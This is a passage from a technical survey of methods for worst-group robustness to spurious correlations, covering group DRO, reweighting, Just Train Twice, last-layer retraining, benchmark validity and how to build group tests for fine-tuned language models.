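
On the image datasets, upweighting alone produced most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy. Group DRO beat it by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA, each no more than about twice the standard error of the difference. Group DRO's advantage was clearest on MultiNLI, where it led by 12.9 points and upweighting did no better than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that upweighting overemphasized the rare group to the detriment of the others. The improvements in worst-group accuracy came with a drop of 1.4 to 3.5 points in average accuracy.

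### Simple balancing and model size

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) later argued, in *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy*, that plain reweighting or subsampling does about as well as the more complex group DRO. The most useful evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who ran both methods under one protocol. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) reprint their results in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*. Resampling scored 77.7% on Waterbirds and 87.4% on CelebA, against 78.6% and 89.0% for group DRO. Both scored 85.6% on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious attribute is an indoor or outdoor background. Balancing is therefore a sensible first method to try when group labels are available, and beating only ERM is weak evidence for a new method.

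Subsampling discards nearly all the data, so it is less obvious why it works. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. They found that making a network much larger than fitting its training data requires can raise error on minority groups even as average error falls. They argue that this happens because training favours solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background only has to memorize the 240 mismatched images, while one that relies on the bird may have to memorize more if many of the birds are hard to recognize. Upweighting leaves this advantage of relying on the background in place, but subsampling removes it, because half the remaining images of each class are mismatched.

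Those experiments concern the size of the network relative to its training data, which is a separate question from whether a larger *pretrained* model helps. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues) tested several versions of CLIP, a family of models pretrained on images with their captions. It kept each model frozen and trained only a linear classifier on top by ERM. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.9% with the ResNet-50 version and 65.9% with the much larger ViT-L/14. But the mid-sized ViT-B/16 reached 66.5%, so size alone doesn't explain the differences. On CelebA, ViT-L/14 reached only 28.3%.

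In *The Group Robustness Is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) studied how class balancing, which needs no group labels, affects ordinary fine-tuning. Upsampling or upweighting the rarer class could make worst-group accuracy decline during fine-tuning until it was no better than without balancing. Discarding examples from the larger class worked better in some cases, depending on how the groups were distributed. Larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with suitable class balancing. A comparison of model sizes that ignores class balance could miss the benefit of a larger model.

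### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training example is expensive, and sometimes nobody knows the spurious attribute in advance. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses the mistakes of one model to guess which examples belong to minority groups:

1. Train a model by ERM and collect the set $E$ of training examples that it misclassifies.
2. Train a second model with extra weight on those examples.

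The loss for the second model is

$$L(\theta)=\lambda\sum_{i\in E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{i\notin E}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

where $\lambda$ is the extra weight. The method assumes that a model relying on a shortcut will get the minority examples wrong. It also requires the first model to make mistakes. ERM trained to completion on Waterbirds classifies every training image correctly, which leaves $E$ empty, so the first run has to stop early. The stopping point and $\lambda$ are both settings to tune.

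Zhu and colleagues checked how well the mistakes identify the minority on Waterbirds, using CLIP's ResNet-50. The set $E$ contained 44 of the 56 waterbirds on land, or 78.6% of the worst group. Only 24.1% of the images in $E$ came from that group, so $E$ must have held about 180 images. Some of the others were probably landbirds on water, which also deserve extra weight, and some were probably just hard to classify.

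Inferred groups are less reliable when a model takes longer to learn the spurious attribute. Joshi and colleagues built two versions of an image dataset called SpuCoSun. Models learn the spurious feature quickly in one version and more slowly in the other, though still before the features that define the class. Just Train Twice scored 63.5% on the fast version and 55.8% on the slow one. Balancing with the true group labels scored 64.4% on the fast version and 69.9% on the slow one, so the slow version wasn't harder in general. Of two other methods that infer groups, one also did worse on the slow version and the other did slightly better.

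### Last-layer retraining

A neural network classifier consists of an *encoder*, which turns the input into a list of numbers called features, and a last layer that combines the features into a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which corrects only the last layer:

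1. Train the whole network by ERM, without group labels.
2. Freeze the encoder and discard the last layer.
3. Fit a new last layer on held-out examples with group labels, giving every group equal weight.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, write the third step as

$$\hat h=\arg\min_h\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\frac{1}{|V_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V_g}\ell(h(\phi(x)),y)+\gamma\lVert h\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ is the frozen encoder, $h$ the new last layer, $G$ the set of groups, $V_g$ the held-out examples in group $g$, and $\gamma$ the strength of a penalty on large weights.

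The published scores for DFR are 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, about level with group DRO. This suggests that the ERM encoder had already learned features of the bird and that much of the failure came from the last layer giving too much weight to the background. DFR still depends on the quality of the encoder, because a new last layer can't recover information the encoder never captured.

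Using the same encoder, Wang and colleagues compared fitting the last layer on group-balanced training data and on group-balanced validation data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the training data and 92.5% with the validation data. On CelebA, the difference was only 1.8 points. They attribute the larger difference on Waterbirds to its smallest training group, which is far smaller than CelebA's. Another likely factor is that the encoder has already fitted the training images, so their features may look cleaner than those of new images. DFR benefits from the balanced validation set of Waterbirds and would probably do worse with one that had the training proportions.

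### Group labels in model selection

All these methods have hyperparameters, such as the stopping point, the penalty strength or the extra weight $\lambda$. Researchers usually choose them by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels. A method that trains without group labels can therefore still need them for validation.

| Method | Group labels for training examples | Group labels for validation examples |
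|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | To choose settings, if tuned for the worst group |
| Upweighting, subsampling | Yes | To choose settings |
| Group DRO | Yes | To choose settings, including $C$ |
| Just Train Twice | No | To choose settings |
| Last-layer retraining | No | To fit the last layer and choose settings |

Published tables sometimes disagree about whether a method uses group labels. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) marks Just Train Twice as using none in training or validation, while Wang and colleagues mark it as using validation labels for selection. Both tables give it the same scores, 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Wang and colleagues are correct, because Liu and colleagues, who introduced the method, tuned it on a validation set with group labels.

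The obvious alternative is to choose settings by average accuracy. We can estimate how much worst-group accuracy this loses from existing scores. Sagawa and colleagues report group DRO under several kinds of regularization, and on each dataset the version with only standard regularization has the best average. Zhu and colleagues' method, Project-Probe-Aggregate (PPA), trains without group labels and has a setting $\tau$ that controls how strongly it corrects for the sizes of the groups it infers. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 2 steadily lowered average accuracy, so choosing by the average would mean $\tau=0$, or no correction. The table compares the worst-group test accuracy of the version with the best average to the highest worst-group test accuracy reported.

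| Method and dataset | Version with the best average | Version with the best worst group | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, Waterbirds | 76.9% | 90.5% | 13.6 |
| Group DRO, CelebA | 41.1% | 88.3% | 47.2 |
| Group DRO, MultiNLI | 66.4% | 77.7% | 11.3 |
| PPA, Waterbirds | 54.4% | 84.3% | 29.9 |
| PPA, CelebA | 29.4% | 91.1% | 61.7 |
| PPA, MetaShift | 86.2% | 90.8% | 4.6 |

These are estimates, since they use test scores and only a few versions of each method. But the losses on CelebA are as large as the methods' benefit. The version of group DRO with the best average accuracy has a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% there, the same as ERM under the same regularization. Joshi and colleagues, who trained more than 5,000 models, report that a poor choice of settings, even from carefully chosen ranges, can lower worst-group accuracy by over 70%.

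Average accuracy is a poor guide because the remedies usually lower it. This problem can look milder than it is on Waterbirds, where the validation set is balanced, so doing better on the minority groups also raises unweighted validation accuracy. With a skewed validation set, the same improvement would raise it much less.

Some methods avoid the problem by inferring groups for model selection too. XRM, which infers groups without any annotations, reached 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA when combined with group DRO, according to the table in Wang and colleagues. Those scores are close to group DRO's with true group labels, so the large losses above come from selecting models by average accuracy and are not inevitable.

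Another option is to fix the settings in advance. Zhu and colleagues had no validation set for BAR, a set of photographs of six actions, each usually shown in one kind of place, so they tested each model as it was at the end of training. With CLIP's ResNet-50, PPA scored 76.8%, Just Train Twice 58.5% and ERM 54.9%. CLIP without further training scored 74.4%, so most of PPA's advantage over ERM came from preserving what CLIP could already do.

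### The best recent scores

Three recent methods show current performance. Park and colleagues minimize the worst group's loss and penalize the last layer for relying on feature differences between examples with the same label but different spurious attributes. Li and colleagues treat an example as a minority example if its features are closer to the centre of another class than to the centre of its own. They then transform the features to remove the spurious part and retrain the last layer on a balanced sample. Wang and colleagues train the encoder on two inferred groups, retrain the last layer on several saved versions of the encoder and keep the best combination. The table also includes CivilComments, a dataset of online comments in which the label is toxicity and the spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions a demographic identity.

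| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO (2019) | Training and selection | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| DFR (2022) | Last layer and selection | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Park and colleagues (2025) | Training | 91.2% | 91.4% | |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | None, by their account | 91.1% | 84.3% | 79.5% |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Last layer and selection | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

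Each of the three teams measured its own method and copied most or all of the scores for competing methods from other papers. This is a weak basis for a ranking, because scores for the same method vary so much. Group DRO scores 91.4% on Waterbirds in the 2019 paper but 78.6% in the table that Park and colleagues reprint. That 12.8-point difference is several times the gap between any two methods in the Waterbirds column. Scores also depend on the pretrained model. Just Train Twice scored 86.7% in its usual setup but 61.7% when Zhu and colleagues ran it on CLIP's ResNet-50.

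Controlled comparisons within a paper are more informative. Wang and colleagues trained four variants of their encoder on Waterbirds, changing one element at a time. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before they retrained the last layer with group labels, and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. Their unmodified method then scored lowest, although the differences were within the variation between training runs. On this dataset, nearly all the benefit of the new training procedure disappeared once the last layer was retrained.

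Progress since 2019 has also been uneven. The best Waterbirds score in the table is only 1.7 points above group DRO's original result. Mislabelled species would keep even a perfect classifier from scoring much higher, so there may be little left to gain on the original version. Scores on CivilComments improved the most, by more than 9 points. On MultiNLI, group DRO's 77.7% is still the highest score that Li and colleagues list, compared with 74.7% for DFR and 73.1% for their own method.

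## The other datasets, and why their rankings disagree

Researchers also use datasets other than Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI to measure a model's reliance on spurious attributes. A training method that does well on one dataset can do poorly on another, so anyone who picks a method based on published scores also has to decide which dataset to trust.

### Seven more datasets

In the last column of the table, "found" means the correlation already existed in the collected data, and "planted" means researchers created it.

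| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | Which of eight demographic identities it mentions | 16, overlapping | Found |
| Coloured MNIST | Is a handwritten digit below 5? | Red or green ink | 4 | Planted |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog? | Indoor or outdoor background | 4 | Found |
| NICO++ | Which of 60 kinds of object? | One of six contexts, such as grass or water | 360 | Found |
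| CheXpert | Does a chest X-ray show any disease? | Patient's race and gender | 12 | Found, but very weak |
| ImageNet backgrounds | Which of 9 kinds of object? | Background | None marked | Found in training, broken on purpose in testing |
| HANS | Does one sentence follow from another? | Word overlap between the sentences | 6 | Found in MultiNLI, broken on purpose in testing |

The usual version of CivilComments comes from the WILDS collection by Koh and colleagues. It covers eight identities (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), and each has one group of toxic comments and one of non-toxic comments. A comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to two groups. This overlap weakens the usual guarantee that accuracy won't fall below the worst group's when the mix of groups changes. On a site where most comments mention two identities, accuracy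 could be lower than in any of the sixteen groups. Comments that mention none of the identities are in no group. Some papers record only whether a comment mentions any identity, which gives four groups without overlap, and their scores are not comparable with scores on the sixteen.

On Coloured MNIST, a classifier that reads every digit perfectly scores only about 75%, because the makers flip a quarter of the labels at random. In the version that Jo and colleagues describe, 80% of the training images labelled 0 (digits 0 to 4) are red and 80% of those labelled 1 (digits 5 to 9) are green. In the test set, 90% of each class has the other colour. Colour alone therefore predicts the label correctly for 80% of the training images, more than the digit does, but for only 10% of the test images. As expected, ERM scored just 3.4% on the worst group. Group DRO and the other methods with the best scores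 all reached about 73%, so they have almost no room to improve.

MetaShift is much milder than Waterbirds. Its smallest group holds 8.6% of the training images, compared with 1.2% in Waterbirds, and ERM already gets 82.6% accuracy on the worst group. NICO++ has far more groups, and Yang and colleagues made it harder by removing from training every combination of object and context with fewer than 75 images, so the test set includes some combinations that are absent from training.

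CheXpert has almost no spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues measure the link between attribute and label by normalized mutual information, which is 0 when the two are independent and 1 when the attribute determines the label. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds and below 0.001 for CheXpert. But CheXpert's classes are very unequal, with roughly nine images of one label for every image of the other.

In ImageNet backgrounds, models train on ordinary photographs and are tested on photographs with backgrounds swapped in from other images. The backgrounds have no labels, so the "worst group" in published scores is the worst-scoring of the nine classes.

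HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, is a diagnostic test for models trained on other data, usually MultiNLI. Such a model may learn to assume that one sentence follows from another whenever all its words appear in the other. HANS contains pairs for which this is wrong, like "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". It covers three forms of overlap, and for each it has pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and pairs where it doesn't. Because the sentences come from templates, a low score may partly reflect their odd style. None of the comparisons of training methods below include HANS.

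### Kinds of shift in SubpopBench

Yang and colleagues built SubpopBench to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including all those above except coloured MNIST and HANS. They tried 16 settings of each method on each dataset and repeated the best one with three random seeds, training more than 10,000 models in all.

Their framework treats an input $x$ as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which determine the label $y$, plus an attribute $a$. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

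$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The framework assumes that the first factor, which in Waterbirds is the evidence from the bird itself, is the same in training and testing. The middle factor is above 1 when the attribute is more common with that label than in general, as water backgrounds are with waterbirds. The last factor is how common the label is. A model trained on skewed data learns the skew in the middle and last factors, and makes errors when the test data don't have it.

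This gives four kinds of shift. The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed, relative to ERM, when Yang and colleagues balanced the data for only one part of the network.

| Kind of shift | What is uneven in training | Balancing the last layer | Balancing the encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Some attribute values are more common with one label | +8.1 points | −0.3 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
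| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalization | Some attribute values are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The full comparison shows the same pattern. Existing methods consistently beat ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, helped little with attribute imbalance, and made no difference or did slight harm when attribute values were missing from training. Part of the disagreement between datasets is therefore unsurprising, because a method designed for one kind of shift won't necessarily do best on another.

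The kinds are hard to separate, though. Yang and colleagues withheld group labels in their main experiments, so "balancing" there means balancing the classes. It helped by 8.1 points on the spurious-correlation datasets, which suggests that unequal classes cause a good part of the failure on those datasets too.

The same entanglement probably explains one of their more useful findings, that settings can be chosen by accuracy on the worst *class* when the validation data has no group labels. Compared with the best possible choice, this lowered worst-group accuracy by only 2.4 points on average. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered it by 10.2 points on average, and by 30.9 on CheXpert. The worst group in these datasets usually belongs to the rarer class, so worst-class accuracy is a reasonable substitute for worst-group accuracy. It would not have worked in the film example, where the classes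 are equal in size and the mixed classifier scores at least 92% on each but only 40% on its worst group.

SubpopBench also shows that methods that raise worst-group accuracy can lower precision, the share of predictions of a class that are correct. On CelebA, with group labels available, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 62.6% to 89.0%. But the lowest precision for any class fell from 76.4% to 61.5%, so nearly four in ten of the people that group DRO classified as blond were not blond.

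### The disagreement in published scores

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, began by reanalysing the scores that Yang and colleagues had published for the case where group labels are available throughout. For each pair of datasets, they computed the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies. The correlation was only mild between Waterbirds and CelebA, and negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. Last-layer retraining (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds, with 91.0%, but the second-worst on NICO++, with 23.7% against 37.6% for ERM. They found similar disagreement in the published WILDS results.

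Across the 19 methods in Yang and colleagues' tables, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ scores works out at about −0.15, but without DFR it is about +0.18. With so few methods, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. It is therefore safer to conclude that a method's Waterbirds score is almost no help in predicting its NICO++ score than that a high score on one predicts a low score on the other.

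NICO++ is also a very noisy test. It has at least 350 groups with no more than 50 test images each. Even if a model's true accuracy were 84% on every group, the lowest of 350 measured accuracies would be around 15 points too low by chance. Some groups must have far fewer than 50 images, because four different methods scored exactly 40.0% in all three of their runs. A method can move several places in the ranking by getting one more image right.

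DFR still did worse than ERM on NICO++, since its average accuracy was also lower, at 75.6% compared with 84.5%. This is probably because DFR fits its last layer on the validation set, which in NICO++ has 8,726 images for 60 classes. But when Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, DFR had the highest score on both datasets, so the ranking depends on what information the methods receive as well as on the dataset.

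### Three requirements for a useful dataset

Bell and colleagues then tested 22 methods themselves, using the SubpopBench procedure, and got different winners from the published scores above. On Waterbirds, for instance, LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, replaced DFR as the best method. The methods that did well most consistently across datasets were reweighting, resampling, group DRO and CRT, which retrains the last layer on balanced classes.

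They propose that a dataset must meet three requirements before its rankings mean anything:

- **Ordinary training must fail.** A model trained by ERM should have clearly different accuracies on different groups. Bell and colleagues measure this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies.
- **Methods must score differently.** If every method gets about the same worst-group accuracy, the dataset can't rank them. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
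- **Similar datasets must agree.** Two datasets that pose a similar problem should rank the methods similarly, and dissimilar ones should agree less.

The first two requirements largely overlap, because datasets with large gaps between groups under ERM also tended to show larger differences between methods. The third is the most original. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires measuring how similar two datasets are.

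Mutual information between the attribute and the label is unsuitable for this purpose because it doesn't reflect whether a model can learn the attribute. If someone replaced every Waterbirds background with random noise but kept the labels "water" and "land" in the records, the mutual information would be unchanged, yet no model could use the background. Bell and colleagues argue that a measure must reflect how strongly the attribute and label are associated, how easily a model learns the attribute, and how easily it learns the task.

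They therefore compare two trained models. One, $M_{\text{ERM}}$, comes from ordinary training. The other, $M_{\text{RW}}$, has the same architecture but comes from reweighting (the upweighting by group size described earlier), which penalizes use of the shortcut. If $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and correct labels of the worst test group, the statistic is

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

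The likelihood of a whole group is a product over its examples, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum of differences in log-probability. Such a sum would grow with the size of the group. The published values are around 1 for groups of hundreds of examples, which makes sense only if $K$ is an average per example:

$$K=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[\log p_{\text{RW}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log p_{\text{ERM}}(y_i\mid x_i)\big]$$

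where $m$ is the number of examples in the group. On this reading, $K$ is the amount by which reweighting lowers the loss on the worst group. If ERM gave the correct label a probability of 20% on every image and the reweighted model gave it 75%, $K$ would be $\log(0.75/0.20)\approx 1.32$, which is the value for Waterbirds. A value near zero means that reweighting makes no difference, and a negative one means that it makes things worse.

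To test for the third requirement, Bell and colleagues take one dataset, compute its agreement (a correlation) with each of the others, and fit a line to agreement against the difference in $K$. The "agreement slope" in the table is how much agreement falls per unit of difference in $K$, so higher is better.

| Dataset | $K$ | Spread across groups under ERM | Spread across methods | Agreement slope |
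|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
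| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.1 | | |

Bell and colleagues made two of these datasets to check the method, and both gave the expected $K$. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it has the same $K$ as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, but its attribute is whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe, which a model can hardly detect from the image, so its $K$ is low.

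They conclude that ImageNet backgrounds meets none of the requirements and that MultiNLI meets the first two but not the third. They stress that this is not a criticism of MultiNLI, whose makers never meant it to test spurious correlation. They also say that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, despite its good results here, because it pairs hair colour with a binary gender that annotators assigned from photographs.

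The paper sets no clear cut-offs. MetaShift passes with a spread of 3.0 points across methods, while ImageNet backgrounds fails with 2.2.

### How far to trust K

The paper's checks support using $K$ to measure changes within one dataset. $K$ rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the spurious correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Using group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values of $K$ (the two sets correlated at 0.97), and changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference.

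Comparing $K$ between datasets is more doubtful, because reweighting by group also evens out the classes. CheXpert has almost no correlation between attribute and label, but its $K$ is slightly higher than that of Waterbirds, probably because of its nine-to-one class imbalance. Across the five image datasets for which both papers give figures (Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift, NICO++ and CheXpert), $K$ has a correlation of about 0.90 with the difference between the largest and smallest class shares, and about 0.20 with normalized mutual information. Five datasets is a small sample, and Animals vs. Plants shows that class imbalance alone doesn't guarantee a high $K$, since its classes are as unequal as those of Waterbirds. Still, a high $K$ is not good evidence that a spurious attribute is the main problem.

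A low $K$ can mislead too. $K$ is negative on MultiNLI, even though ERM fails on the worst group and group DRO reached 75.6% there in the reruns. Sagawa and colleagues had already found that upweighting did no better than ERM on MultiNLI, while group DRO helped a great deal. $K$ measures whether one remedy works, so a low value doesn't show whether a dataset has no shortcut or has one that needs a different remedy. The training settings may also have contributed to the negative value. Bell and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.001 for the models behind $K$. If they used it for BERT too, it was ten times the highest BERT learning rate in SubpopBench.

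The verdict on MultiNLI has another weakness. Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for the image datasets and BERT for the text datasets, and they say in a footnote that $K$ values from the two models can't be compared. MultiNLI and CivilComments are the only text datasets in the study, so the verdicts that MultiNLI fails and CivilComments passes must rest almost entirely on such comparisons. The third requirement therefore remains practically untested for text.

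Even among text models, $K$ would need to be measured separately for each model. Yang and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2, an early text-generating model, with ERM on CivilComments, with group labels available for choosing settings. BERT reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.2%, while GPT-2 reached only 14.7%.

The third requirement is also circular. If a dataset disagrees with others of similar $K$, it may be a poor test, or $K$ may be a poor measure of similarity, and the analysis can't distinguish the two. Each line is fitted to at most about ten points. Waterbirds and Citybirds share their birds, group sizes and $K$, so they are almost bound to agree, which helps give them the highest slopes in the table.

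### Changes inside the minority group

Methods can rank differently on two test sets with the same task, attribute and groups if the examples within a group differ. Jo and colleagues showed this in 2025 with the altered CelebA and Waterbirds sets described earlier, where the minority test groups are blond men with glasses in CelebA and seabirds on land in Waterbirds. They also rotated the test images of one minority group in coloured MNIST (red digits labelled 1) by 90 degrees. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of four existing methods before and after these changes. PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the data.

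| Method | Coloured MNIST | Altered | CelebA | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 65.9% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 73.3% | 42.9% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| PDE | 72.6% | 65.3% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| DFR | 59.8% | 28.0% | 80.7% | 50.3% |

PDE drops from first to third on CelebA, as does LISA on coloured MNIST. The CelebA change is weak evidence, because PDE's altered score varied by 11 points between runs. LISA's drop is much larger than the variation between runs. LISA had scored about as well as group DRO when both were close to the maximum, but it ended up 23 points behind.

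Jo and colleagues' method did best on the altered sets, with 71.8% on coloured MNIST and 72.1% on CelebA. It extends group DRO by training on slightly shifted versions of each example's features, with larger shifts for smaller groups. They designed the method for this kind of change and also chose the changes, so other changes might favour it less. More generally, the 56 or 1,387 training examples in a minority group can't cover everything that belongs in it, and the original test sets have the same gaps because they were drawn from the same sources.

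### A recipe for choosing a dataset

For someone with a new dataset and no time to try 22 methods, Bell and colleagues suggest the following:

1. Train the model on the new dataset twice, once by ERM and once with reweighting, and compute $K$.
2. Among the benchmark datasets that meet the three requirements, find the one with the closest $K$.
3. Use the method that scores best on that benchmark.

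They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. Seven came from the table above, and the eighth was Dollar Street, which contains photographs of household objects from around the world, grouped by region. They compared the recipe with two simpler strategies: using group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks, and using resampling, the method with the best average over only the valid ones. By their count, the recipe gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, including a tie with resampling on NICO++.

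The size of the differences matters more than the count. Averaged over the eight datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for group DRO, 71.8% for the recipe and 72.3% for resampling. The recipe never beat the better of the other two strategies by much more than a point, and on coloured MNIST it gained only 0.1 points. Its one serious mistake was on MetaShift, where the closest valid benchmark was coloured MNIST. There the recipe led to LISA, which scored 72.3%, while resampling scored 80.0%. The simpler strategies had an advantage, though, because their averages seem to include the dataset under test.

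On this evidence, it makes sense to start with resampling if the new dataset has group labels, and to treat the closest benchmark as a suggestion for what to try next. Reweighting also needs group labels, and a tester who has them can compare two or three methods directly on the new data, which is more reliable than inferring the best method from another dataset.

The recipe is not yet usable for text. Bell and colleagues had to leave CivilComments out of the test because the only other text dataset was MultiNLI, which they had rejected. Anyone fine-tuning a language model would first need to find several valid text datasets and measure $K$ on that model for each one.

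## How to build a group test for a fine-tuned language model

Few text datasets exist for testing whether fine-tuning teaches a language model a shortcut, so testers often have to build their own. The basic design is the same as for Waterbirds. The tester fine-tunes the model on data in which an irrelevant attribute usually goes with the label, then measures accuracy on each combination of attribute and label.

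With a language model, the tester also has to allow for unknown pretraining data, which may include the test questions. The tester must also allow for free-text answers, which may themselves contain the attribute.

This section uses a larger version of the film-review example. Of its 2,000 training reviews, 950 are favourable romance reviews, 950 are unfavourable horror reviews, and the two minority groups (unfavourable romance and favourable horror) have 50 each.

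### Choose and label the attribute

The attribute must be irrelevant to the task, which is a matter of judgement, and the model must be able to detect it. Bell and colleagues checked the second condition for their Animals vs. Plants dataset by training a linear classifier to identify the region from a pretrained network's features. The classifier did no better than chance. With an instruction-tuned model, a tester can check this condition by asking the model for the genre of a few hundred reviews.

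A tester who starts from an existing dataset may not know which attribute to test. One way to find out is to train a model on only part of the input. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) did this with SNLI, hiding the first sentence of each pair from a small language model. Random guessing would label 33.3% of the pairs correctly, but the model labeled 61.6% correctly, so the second sentences must contain patterns that correlate with the labels. This shows that a shortcut is available, but a group test is needed to show whether a model that sees the whole input uses it.

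Every review then needs a genre label. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT mark which texts mention a concept such as food or music, and kept only the labels it gave twice. To check its accuracy, they had it label restaurant reviews that people had already marked for mentions of service. It matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, close to the 92.9% average agreement among the annotators.

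Labelling genre with 90% accuracy is good enough for large groups but not for small ones. If there are 950 favourable romance reviews and 50 favourable horror reviews, a labeller that gets 10% of each genre wrong will label 95 romance reviews and 45 horror reviews as horror. About two thirds of the favourable reviews labelled horror would then be romance reviews. People should therefore check every review that a model assigns to a minority group.

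### Decide whether the attribute is in the prompt or the answer

The review is part of the prompt, so the tester knows its genre, and therefore the test item's group, before the model answers. Worst-group accuracy then works as it does for a classifier, as long as the answers can be reduced to labels. For example, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had a model rate restaurant reviews and told it to output only a number from 0 to 4.

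An attribute in the answer, such as the irrelevant dates that Shuieh and colleagues used, needs a different measurement. Comparing the accuracy of answers with and without a date can mislead, because the model's answers determine which questions fall in each group, so the groups differ between models. If a model adds dates mostly when answering easy questions, dates will appear to improve its accuracy.

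It is sounder to report both accuracy over all questions and how often the answers contain a date, and to compare these figures with those of a model trained without the correlation. The tester can also write four answers to each test question: one correct and one incorrect, each with and without a date. The tester then counts how often the model gives the correct answer without a date a higher probability than the incorrect answer with one. This restores fixed groups, but it measures how the model ranks answers written by other people, and the model itself may write something different. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities, so this count too is useful only in comparison with another model's.

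### Set the correlation and decide about minority examples

Researchers often create a correlation by filtering. Among texts that mention a given concept, Zhou and colleagues kept only those with the more common label. Filtering is quick, but it shrinks the training set and changes the balance of labels. Sampling a fixed number of reviews from each group avoids both problems. Every version of the training set can then have 2,000 reviews, half of them favourable, and differ only in how strongly genre correlates with the verdict.

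Training at several correlation strengths is worthwhile if the budget allows. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that models of up to 1 billion parameters recalled facts less accurately as the correlation grew stronger. A trend like this is more convincing than a single low score because fewer other explanations fit it.

When the spurious correlation is at full strength, the training data contains no minority examples. Wichers and colleagues chose this design, so every training review that mentioned a restaurant's ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. This makes the model most likely to learn the shortcut, but nothing in the data shows that the shortcut is wrong, and methods that reweight minority examples can't be used. Keeping a few minority examples makes the data more like most real datasets and tests whether a training method can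 use them as evidence against the shortcut.

### Build a balanced test set that the model has not seen

The tester should set aside an equal number of test reviews for each group before skewing the training data. With 500 per group, the standard error on each group's accuracy is at most about 2 points. Wichers and colleagues instead reversed the correlation in their test set, which gives a single number that is very sensitive to the shortcut. Averaging the accuracies of the two minority groups in a balanced test set gives the same information, and the balanced set also shows how the model does on the majority groups.

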